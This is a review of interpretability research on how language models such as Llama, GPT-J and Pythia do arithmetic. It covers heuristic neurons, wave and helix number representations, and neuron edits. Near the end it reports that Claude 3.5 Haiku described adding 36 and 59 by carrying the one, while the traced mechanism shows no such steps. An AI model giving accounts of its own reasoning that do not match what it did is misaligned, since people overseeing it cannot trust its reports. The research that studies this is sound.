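Nikankin and colleagues automated the labelling with the overlap test outlined earlier, because 3,200 neurons per operation are too many to inspect by eye. For example, 4,216 subtractions of numbers from 0 to 300 have a result from 150 to 180. To test a neuron for that range, they take the 4,216 subtractions for which it most strongly promotes the correct answer. The neuron gets the label if more than 60% of these have a result in the range.

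A neuron can receive several labels, and 91% of the top neurons received at least one. The researchers couldn't identify the activation patterns of the rest. There is no answer key for what a neuron does, so they chose the 60% overlap threshold by checking a range of thresholds by hand for false and missed matches. The threshold is stricter for some rules than for others, because a random ranking would overlap with the 150-to-180 list by about 9% but with the list for "the first number is even" by about 50%.

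The size of these lists is also evidence against memorisation. This neuron responds to thousands of subtractions and promotes a range of answers, most of them wrong for any one problem, whereas a stored table would have a separate entry for each problem.

### How three rules single out 158

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possible answers to 226 − 68. Two more rules are enough to reduce them to one. Suppose that a second neuron promotes answers ending in 8, and a third promotes answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. These two are only illustrations. Nikankin and colleagues searched for rules of both kinds, but the neuron for 150 to 180 is the only one of the three that they show for this problem. If each rule gives one point to every answer that satisfies it, the scores for some of the candidates are:

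| Candidate answer | 128 | 155 | 158 | 168 | 178 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, and each rule is necessary in this example. Without the remainder rule, 158 ties with 168 and 178. Without the range rule, it ties with nine other numbers up to 300 (8, 38, 68 and so on, up to 278). In the model, hundreds of neurons contribute with different strengths, and many of their patterns overlap, so the right answer can often keep its lead when one rule is missing.

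### What happens when the rules are removed

Nikankin and colleagues tested this with two ablation experiments. In one, they took a single heuristic, such as "the first number is even", and set all the neurons with that label to zero. They measured the model's accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that don't. Accuracy should fall more on the problems that fit, and for most heuristics it did. On average, accuracy on these problems fell from 95% to 66%.

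Two-thirds of the answers stayed correct after the removal of a heuristic that applied to them. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their pattern. A neuron for even first numbers may respond to most such problems but stay inactive for 226 − 68, so removing it doesn't affect that answer. Second, each problem fits several unrelated heuristics, and the remaining ones still promote the right answer.

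If redundancy is the cause, removing several heuristics at once should do more damage. In the other experiment, the researchers took a single problem and listed all the heuristics that should apply to it, given its inputs and correct answer. They then zeroed the neurons that best matched these heuristics. Accuracy dropped sharply, much more than when they zeroed the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. This happened in all four models, most clearly in the two Llama models.

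This is good evidence that the labels identify neurons on which a particular answer depends, but weaker evidence that the neurons work independently. For direct heuristics, the matching procedure already favours neurons that promote the correct answer, so removing them was bound to lower that answer's logit. An organised procedure could also fail on particular problems if it lost the parts those problems need. A small exploratory analysis of Llama 3 8B in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that the heuristic neurons may be components of circuits for individual digits.

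### Turning 136 into 137

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model produce a particular wrong answer. This is a harder test of what neurons do than setting them to zero, which can only spoil an answer. They worked mainly with addition in Llama3-8B, on 10,000 problems with inputs and results up to 999. They used patching to identify the 320 neurons with the largest effects. Setting all 320 to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%.

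Du and colleagues wanted to control single digits of the result, so they looked for neurons with labels such as "ends in 6". The overlap test with its 60% threshold found such a label for only 66 of the 320 neurons. This is compatible with the 91% that Nikankin and colleagues reported, because their list also included ranges, remainders and patterns in the inputs. Still, the low count suggests that a neuron's strongest responses give an incomplete picture of what it contributes.

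Du and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons together. It was over 90% accurate for each of the ones, tens and hundreds digits. Its weights also show how much each neuron matters for each digit, including neurons that the overlap test does not label.

Researchers ranked neurons by their importance for each digit and used the ranking to edit the model's answers. The model answers 120 + 16 with 136. To change the answer to 137, they set the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 6" to zero. They then set the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 7" to their average activations when the answer ends in 7. Across all pairs of digits, such edits produced the intended final digit in 81.4% of cases. The success rate was 68.1% for the tens digit but only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons.

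Editing neurons to change an answer's final digit from 0 to 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it from 0 to 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. If every final digit had its own separate set of neurons, the distance between the digits shouldn't matter. Du and colleagues suspect that the model represents numbers in a helix, where neighbouring values lie close together. The failed changes from 0 to 2 included special cases such as 299 + 1, which equals a round hundred, and 360 + 360. The edit may have failed on 360 + 360 because the model also has neurons for two equal inputs, which these edits didn't target.

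The method worked less well for subtraction and in other models. For subtraction, the classifier stayed below 90% accuracy even with 640 neurons, and edits to 150 of them produced the intended final digit 61.4% of the time. For addition, edits succeeded 49% of the time in the smaller Llama3.2-3B and 43% of the time in Llama3-70B. The success rate was lowest in the largest of the three models, perhaps because it spreads the task over more neurons.

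These edits are stronger evidence than the ablations because an edit is unlikely to produce a chosen wrong digit by accident, while damage to a network can have many causes. The edits also show that the model's digits are partly separable. Either a bag of heuristics or a more organised method that handles digits in parallel would explain this. These results all concern sums written only in numerals. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons also serve word problems and code.

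### Why the bag sometimes gives the wrong answer

Llama3-8B gets 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong, even though all the numbers are short. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might have too few heuristic neurons that match a problem, or it might have enough, but they promote the right answer too weakly. Promotion could be weak because neurons fail to respond to a problem that fits their pattern, or because their values give the correct token a low score.

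Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. For each problem, they counted the neurons whose heuristics applied. The wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, so the results did not support the idea that the model errs because too few heuristics apply. They then multiplied each neuron's activation by the score that its value vector gives the correct answer, and summed the products. This total was slightly higher for the problems that the model got right. They conclude that the model errs mainly because the neurons promote the correct answer too weakly.

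The evidence for this conclusion is thin because the difference was slight and the sample had only 100 problems. Nikankin and colleagues also measured only what the neurons add to the right answer. A model gives the answer with the highest logit, so the outcome depends on how far the right answer leads its closest rival. In the three-rule example, if the remainder neuron responds weakly and contributes 0.2 points instead of 1, 158 has 2.2 points and 168 has 2. If another neuron then adds 0.3 points to 168, the model answers 168. All three rules still match the problem, so counting matching neurons would not reveal the error. Neither would the total for 158, which would be much the same whether or not 168 received the extra points.

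Another experiment also suggests that a model often represents the right answer internally but outputs a different one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, while it added three-digit numbers. Half of the problems were ones the model got wrong, but simple probes on the later layers still identified the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy.

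A probe can sometimes do the arithmetic itself. To check for this, Sun and colleagues probed layer 5 for the input numbers and recovered most of their digits with at least 95% accuracy. If the probes were adding the numbers themselves, they should also have found the sum at that layer, but they found it only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues think the activations more likely contain partial, noisy information about the right answer than a clean copy of it, and that the probe refines this information while the model fails to decode it fully. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so its errors may have different causes from Llama3-8B's.

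Du and colleagues also corrected errors by editing neurons. In their sample, Llama3-8B got the final digit wrong 388 times, and editing 50 neurons corrected 213 of these answers. The edit both strengthens neurons for the correct digit and silences neurons for a wrong one, so its success doesn't show whether the errors arose because the first group was too weak or the second too strong. The edit also requires knowing the correct final digit in advance.

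### When the heuristics appear in training

The small networks that learn modular addition first memorise their training problems and later switch to the trigonometric method. A language model's heuristics could likewise replace an earlier method or eventually be replaced by an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B, because its developers have published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training. They studied 13 checkpoints, from step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did well enough at arithmetic, to the final one at step 143,000.

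The share of the final heuristic neurons that already had the same label rose gradually during training, with no sudden jump like the one in grokking. Earlier checkpoints also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their role. To find out how much these mattered, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness at each checkpoint with all of its heuristic neurons, and again with only those it shared with the final model. On average, the shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution to performance.

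Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the heuristics existed alongside an unrelated mechanism that produced most of the correct answers early in training. If so, removing the heuristics from an early checkpoint should have done little harm. At each checkpoint, they took 50 correctly answered problems per operation and zeroed 5, 10 or 25 heuristic neurons per layer that matched each problem. With 25, accuracy fell almost to zero at every checkpoint, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. They take this as evidence that a separate algorithm is unlikely to have existed at any stage.

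This is convincing for the period after step 23,000, at least for the problems that Pythia could solve. But the first 23,000 steps, when the ability arose, remain unexamined, and an early phase of memorisation could have begun and ended in that time. Pythia also still gets 70% of additions and 96% of subtractions wrong at the end of training, so its history can't show whether a model that gets 99% of subtractions right, like Llama3-70B, went through a later change.

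### Does better arithmetic need a different kind of model?

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that improving the mathematical abilities of language models may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Adjustments to a finished model, such as steering its activations, may not be enough, because if a model contains no general algorithm, a small adjustment can't bring one out. They also suggest that models may settle on simple rules early and then keep reinforcing them.

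Nikankin and colleagues' own accuracy figures complicate this argument. They report similar circuits and heuristic neurons in all four models, yet accuracy on subtraction ranges from 4% in Pythia to 99% in Llama3-70B. A bag of heuristics is therefore compatible with both very bad and very good arithmetic, at least up to 300. The researchers suggest that Llama3-70B has a more developed bag because it is larger and its training was more modern. The comparison can't separate the effects of size, data and training method, but all four models are transformers of broadly the same design, so large improvements were possible without a new kind of architecture.

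Extra training also helps. Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model of the same family, on problems with three numbers, which pretrained models of this size mostly get wrong. Its accuracy reached about 40%, and the later MLPs at the last token, which had mattered little before, became important. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on plain arithmetic before school word problems did the calculations in those problems 11.7% better on average. Both studies used ordinary training with more suitable data, but neither determined whether the models had learned an algorithm or only better heuristics.

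Nikankin and colleagues did not test methods for adjusting a trained model, but later results suggest that such methods have some use. The edits by Du and colleagues corrected more than half of the wrong final digits, but required knowing the right one. Sun and colleagues removed this requirement by training a probe to detect errors and asking the model to redo the steps that the probe flagged. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps in word problems without making any correct steps wrong. These improvements are modest, roughly as Nikankin and colleagues would expect.

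Tests with much longer numbers give better support for their conclusion. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Bie and colleagues conclude that these models' architectures, data and training practices were not sufficient for accurate addition. But they didn't look inside the models, and they point out that the bag-of-heuristics findings cover only answers that a model produces in a single step. A 100-digit sum takes many steps, and the errors could come from losing track of the digits, whatever mechanism adds them. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better because it usually used a short program to do the addition.

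## Whether the heuristics are parts of one trigonometric method

Many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled respond to numbers with a particular remainder, such as results divisible by 8. In the small networks that add modulo 113, neurons of this kind are parts of a single trigonometric method. Researchers have also found sines and cosines in pretrained models, and some conclude that these models run an algorithm too.

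Nikankin and colleagues knew of the first such results but called them "only a partial view", because many other features and rules contribute to the answers across the four operations. A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) took the opposite position in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, arguing that models trained on general text "naturally learn to implement complex mathematical algorithms". Both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

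### A rough size and an exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of new problems correctly. Then they applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP layer.

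For "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, most MLP layers raised the scores of numbers close to 108. One MLP layer raised the scores of even numbers, and another those of numbers ending in 8. Nearly all the attention layers also raised the scores of numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by some number. When the researchers split the final logits into waves and added up only the five strongest, the total peaked at 108. The long waves indicated roughly how large the answer was, and the short ones determined the exact number.

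To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They drew the line between long and short at a period of about 10. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also had the expected form. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the final digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6.

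Nikankin and colleagues note that this model had extra training on addition, which might have created the mechanism. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence against that. When they trained the same network on addition from scratch, it developed no such waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller version reached 54% from scratch, but 100% when it started with a pretrained model's number embeddings (the starting vectors of the number tokens). The periodic structure therefore comes from ordinary text. They also found waves with the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, which had no extra training on addition and were given only four worked examples in the prompt.

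The evidence on commercial models is weaker. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's wrong answers were all off by multiples of 10, as we would expect from the Fourier account, but any method that handles the final digit separately could produce the same errors.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested pretrained models, without further training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, far more than the 23% that Nikankin and colleagues measured, probably because Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and a prompt that told the model to output only a number.

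They propose that the vector for a number a contains a part that grows steadily with a and four parts that go round in circles:

helix(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and C is a matrix that places them in the model's much larger vector. With a single period T, the formula describes a helix that rises with a and completes a turn every T numbers. When T is 10, 68 is at the same point on the circle as 8 and 78, but at a different height.

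To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix for a, and measured how far the logit of a + b rose. They compared this with the effect of the real vector and of an approximation that keeps the nine directions in which the vectors vary most. This approximation has as many dimensions as the helix but assumes no particular shape. The table gives the largest effect in any layer of GPT-J for addition and for four other tasks:

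| Task | Real vector | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, whole-number part | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the real vector's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain this result. Removing the helix directions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. But in the last three tasks, the general approximation outperforms the helix, so the vectors probably hold other information that these tasks use. This supports Nikankin and colleagues' objection, at least for tasks other than addition and subtraction.

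Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that waves make the model less sensitive to noise. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding their positions along it. The line fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

### What the helix account leaves out

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds using a version of the Clock, the method used by small networks trained on modular addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits. At some layers, the nine-number helix for a + b can replace the model's activations more effectively than a general approximation with 27 dimensions.

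This account may also explain why Zhou and colleagues found remainders in the output of attention layers. In GPT-J, five late attention heads pass the helix for a + b from earlier MLPs to the logits, so attention could carry the exact remainder without having computed it.

The researchers also selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and modelled the input to each as a sum of waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the model kept about 75% of its original performance.

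The largest gap in the evidence is the addition step itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model represents the two numbers as helices and produces a helix for their sum, but they could not isolate the computation in between. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for sums of angles. As they note, the Pizza networks reached a similar result by a different method, so the output alone can't show which method the model uses.

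In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b also had a weaker effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified or additional methods, partly because the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B look different from those in GPT-J. So the two accounts rest mainly on different models.

GPT-J's errors fit the wave account. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. This is a better explanation than missed carries, which could produce answers that are 10 too low, because those answers were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10.

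### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, comes closest to filling the gap. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where Llama-3.1-8B combines its two inputs. In questions about hours, weekdays and months, they could swap either input separately just before the MLP of layer 18, and could swap the result just after it.

They then looked for neurons in this MLP that write mainly into the subspace holding the sum, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of what this layer contributes, though they don't add by themselves, since the rest of the model stayed intact in both experiments.

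The activation of each neuron rises and falls with the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The neuron also writes to the sine and cosine directions for the same period. The prompt "four hours after 18:00" shows how the groups could work together. Each group has a circle with as many places as its period:

| Period | Place of 18 | Place of 4 | Place of the sum | Answers at that place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
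| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 … |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32 … |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2, 22, 42 … |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22, 72 … |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22, 122 … |

Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow on the circle, whose length depends on the neuron's activation. The arrows are added together, so no single one has to point to the answer. In this example, arrows from six neurons in the period 5 group added up to one that pointed roughly at place 2. The groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all pointed in about the right direction, while those for 50 and 100 were almost inactive.

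If each of the four active groups scored the answers with a cosine wave of equal weight, 22 would get 4 points, 12 would get 2, and 21 and 23 would get about 1.1. But 2 would also get 4 points, because 2 and 22 occupy the same place on all four circles. Something else in the model has to rule out 2. A neuron that responds to a range of results would be enough, since this takes only a rough estimate of the answer's size.

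The neurons may also combine the inputs through the kind of product that the trigonometric identities need. A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In one period-5 neuron, one factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. The product is large, for example, when adding six hours to 15:00. About 17 of the 28 neurons separate the inputs this way in the hours task, but none do in plain addition, where both factors depend on both numbers. The researchers therefore show which neurons produce the sum, but not that these neurons follow the textbook identities.

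When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the errors involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

### Six months after August

The same neurons help to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months on a circle, so the model could instead have moved six places round the circle from August.

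They tested this by moving the sum between tasks. When they copied the sum's subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from the month question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, and never a month. When month questions had the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, copying from them also produced different numbers. Sometimes the model answered 114 instead of 14, possibly because it never needs the hundreds digit for months.

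The model's mistakes also fit this account. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 100% when the sum was 12 or less, 68% when it was 13 to 24, and 31% when it was 25 to 36. If the model computed the answer on a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. The circle of months also became readable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 had produced the sum.

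Many of the errors seem to arise when the model converts the sum into a month. For example, the model answers incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October. October is month 10, so the sum is 30 and the correct answer is June. When the researchers moved the internal sum from such failed questions into addition prompts, the correct sum appeared in 63% of the interventions. This is about the same rate as for month questions in general, so the model may compute the sum equally well whether or not its final answer is right.

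Feucht and colleagues did not determine how the conversion happens. For weekdays, the internal numbers were 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5, and they can't fully explain why. They could change answers by setting the waves to those of another sum, but only after making the waves ten times stronger, and this largely failed on some prompts. Later layers therefore probably use other information besides the waves at layer 18.

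### How training decides which structure forms

A model's number embeddings can contain waves that the model may not be able to use. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model they examined. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The researchers, four of whom also worked on the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, warn that such peaks alone are unreliable evidence that a model has learned remainders. The filtering experiments in the 2024 study don't depend on this inference, because they changed the model's answers.

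Suppose a model represented each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. The average code would rise steadily from numbers ending in 0 to those ending in 9, then start again, giving a strong wave with period 10. But 59, 68, 77 and 86 would all have the code 14, so the code would not determine the final digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. Fu and colleagues use codes of this type to prove that a strong wave does not guarantee a readable remainder.

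They then trained networks with about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read remainders from the embeddings, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For the remainder modulo 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored near 0, even though its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's. Scores also depended on the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. The transformer scored 85 with an optimiser called Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW, while another type of network did slightly better with AdamW.

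In networks trained only on addition, whether probes could read remainders depended on the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. When numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split each one into groups of three digits, so the network had to add each group modulo 1,000. Probes could then read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. When numbers went only up to 999, each was a single token and the task required no remainders. The waves then differed from run to run, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the network learned to add new pairs from one random starting point but not from the other.

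The base of the number system also matters. Training on sums in base 15 produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. The periods in Llama's neurons therefore probably reflect people's use of base 10, rather than any general advantage of 2, 5 and 10.

### Imprecise numbers and wrong answers

If models add using wave patterns in their number embeddings, a number whose embedding doesn't fit the pattern should cause errors. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that assumes a wave pattern. In most of the models they tested, the probe identified almost every number from its embedding alone, including numbers not used to train the probe.

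They then counted how many wrong answers involved an input number that the probe misread. The share was 41% for OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but only 8% for Llama 3 8B and 5% for Llama 3 1B. These shares are hard to judge without knowing how many problems contain a misread number. For Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, and only 4 occurred as an input in the addition test. About 0.4% of the problems contain a 4, so a share of 5% is more than ten times what would be expected by chance, though the other 95% of errors need a different explanation.

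Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers to fit the pattern. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the imprecise embeddings cause some of the errors, although the experiment covers only four numbers in one model.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its number embeddings barely show the wave pattern, and the probe did poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore does not require wave-shaped embeddings. The model might still form waves in later layers, since the helix in GPT-J became much more effective after the first layer.

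A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), found wave patterns throughout the layers of six models from three families. Pushing activations towards the pattern for the correct answer fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, which extends the evidence beyond addition. However, this required knowing the right answer. The study also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so the exception remains unexplained.

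### One neuron, two descriptions

Consider a neuron whose activation depends on the sum s in the following way:

activation = cos(2π(s − 2)/5)

The activation is 1 when s leaves remainder 2 after division by 5. It is 0.31 for remainders 1 and 3, and −0.81 for 0 and 4. In the labelling test of Nikankin and colleagues, the prompts that activate this neuron most strongly would match the list of all sums with remainder 2. If the neuron also promotes numbers with that remainder, it counts as a heuristic. It is also one term in a Fourier sum. The test uses only the strongest responses, so it can't distinguish a neuron whose activation follows a wave from one that responds only to remainder 2.

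For addition, the two accounts can describe the same neurons and still differ on how they fit together. Unlike the rules in a bag, which need no coordination, the neurons for one period in a Fourier sum have to work together so that their arrows point to the right place for every sum. The period-5 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B come close to doing this. Month questions also require a fixed order, since the model has to compute 14 before it can convert it into February, and that order is hard to reconcile with an unordered bag.

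A trigonometric method should also work about equally well for every remainder, while a bag of heuristics may handle some remainders and not others. The evidence so far is mixed. The edits by Du and colleagues worked best between nearby digits, which suggests a circle or helix rather than ten separate rules. But Llama-3.1-8B has a neuron that promotes even answers when both inputs are even and not when both are odd, although the sum is even in both cases. Other neurons would have to cover the odd inputs. Researchers could check for gaps by removing all the neurons for one period and comparing how much performance drops for each remainder.

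Some of the heuristics don't look like parts of this method. The neurons for multiples of 13, for two equal inputs and for small sets of division results don't follow the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Whether range neurons belong to it is less clear. A single wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 would also peak at 65 and 265, so most of its strongest responses would lie outside the range from 150 to 180, and it would fail the labelling test. But several waves together could produce a single peak. Fitting waves to all the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled would show how many the trigonometric account can explain.

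Another test would be to use larger numbers than these studies did. A neuron that follows a true wave should keep the same period, while a rule learned for particular numbers may stop applying. In GPT-J, the number vectors change abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. Their evidence for the Clock therefore covers only inputs below 100. Feucht and colleagues also tested inputs only up to 100, and their model got about 5% of those sums wrong. Even if its neurons form one connected procedure, that procedure is not an algorithm in the strict sense.

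## How models handle digits and carries, and where the sums go wrong

Children learn to add column by column, from right to left, and to carry a one whenever a column reaches 10. A model also has to account for carries, though it isn't obvious how a bag of heuristics or a sum of waves would do so. Many wrong sums begin with an error in the carry.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Zhou and colleagues found a similar split between rough size and exact remainder in GPT-2-XL.

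On the size path, units that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate units for "the sum is near 92". On the other path, a unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates units for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so it gets the most support from the two paths together.

Neither path carries a digit. The 6 and the 9 make 15, but the last-digit path passes on only the 5. The size estimate accounts for the extra ten because it uses the whole numbers 36 and 59, not just their tens digits. The answer is right as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. With an estimate of 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is 10 below the true sum of 95. Most of GPT-J's wrong sums were off by exactly 10.

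A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so to find the paths, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. Its 30 million units, called features, are each active on few inputs, which makes them easier to label. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised the activity of which others, from the input to the answer. They labelled the arithmetic features by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In a grid of these sums, a feature for sums near 92 is active along a diagonal band, while one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active at regularly spaced points.

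Features of the second type, which the researchers call lookup-table features, help explain how a unit can respond to a result that the model hasn't produced yet. Suppose a unit only adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums contain the same four digits. The unit therefore can't detect a sum of 5 directly from the digits, but it can if an earlier layer has units that respond to particular pairs of digits.

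In companion experiments, the same team suppressed parts of each path. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed largely intact, and the model output 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it output 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which is good evidence that the paths are separate. The new last digits are harder to explain. The 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, but adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2, not 1.

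Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The features reproduce the original model imperfectly, and the published cases are the successful ones. The account of 36 + 59 is therefore best read as proof that this mechanism exists rather than as a full description of how the model adds.

### The same lookup in a bibliography

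The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the next starts at minute 6. The feature is active where the model has to predict the end of that period, at minute 45.

Another example is a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* first appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. For volume 36, the model predicts 1995. Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

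The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards the answer 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph behind this account only suggestive. If it is right, the model doesn't need a separate set of addition rules for every context. It still has to recognise when a text calls for addition and which numbers to add, and how it does so remains unknown.

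The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, as taught in school. When they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of those steps. They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that didn't give it a description of its own method. The paths they found produce 95 without a carry, though they can't rule one out elsewhere in the model because their method misses part of the computation.

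### A group of neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* describes a different arrangement, in which separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. The paper mainly studies Llama 3 8B, which must produce all three digits of a result in a single token.

The researchers scored each neuron for each digit position. A neuron gets a high units score if its activation is similar for all sums with the same units digits, such as 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which both require 7 + 1, and different for sums with other units digits. Neurons that score above a threshold form the group for that position, and the researchers report the threshold that worked best.

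They tested the groups by swapping activations between sums. The model answers 347 + 231 with 578 and 261 + 512 with 773. If they copy only the units group from the second sum into the first, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often such swaps changed the answer as intended, over 200 pairs of additions without carries:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
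| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
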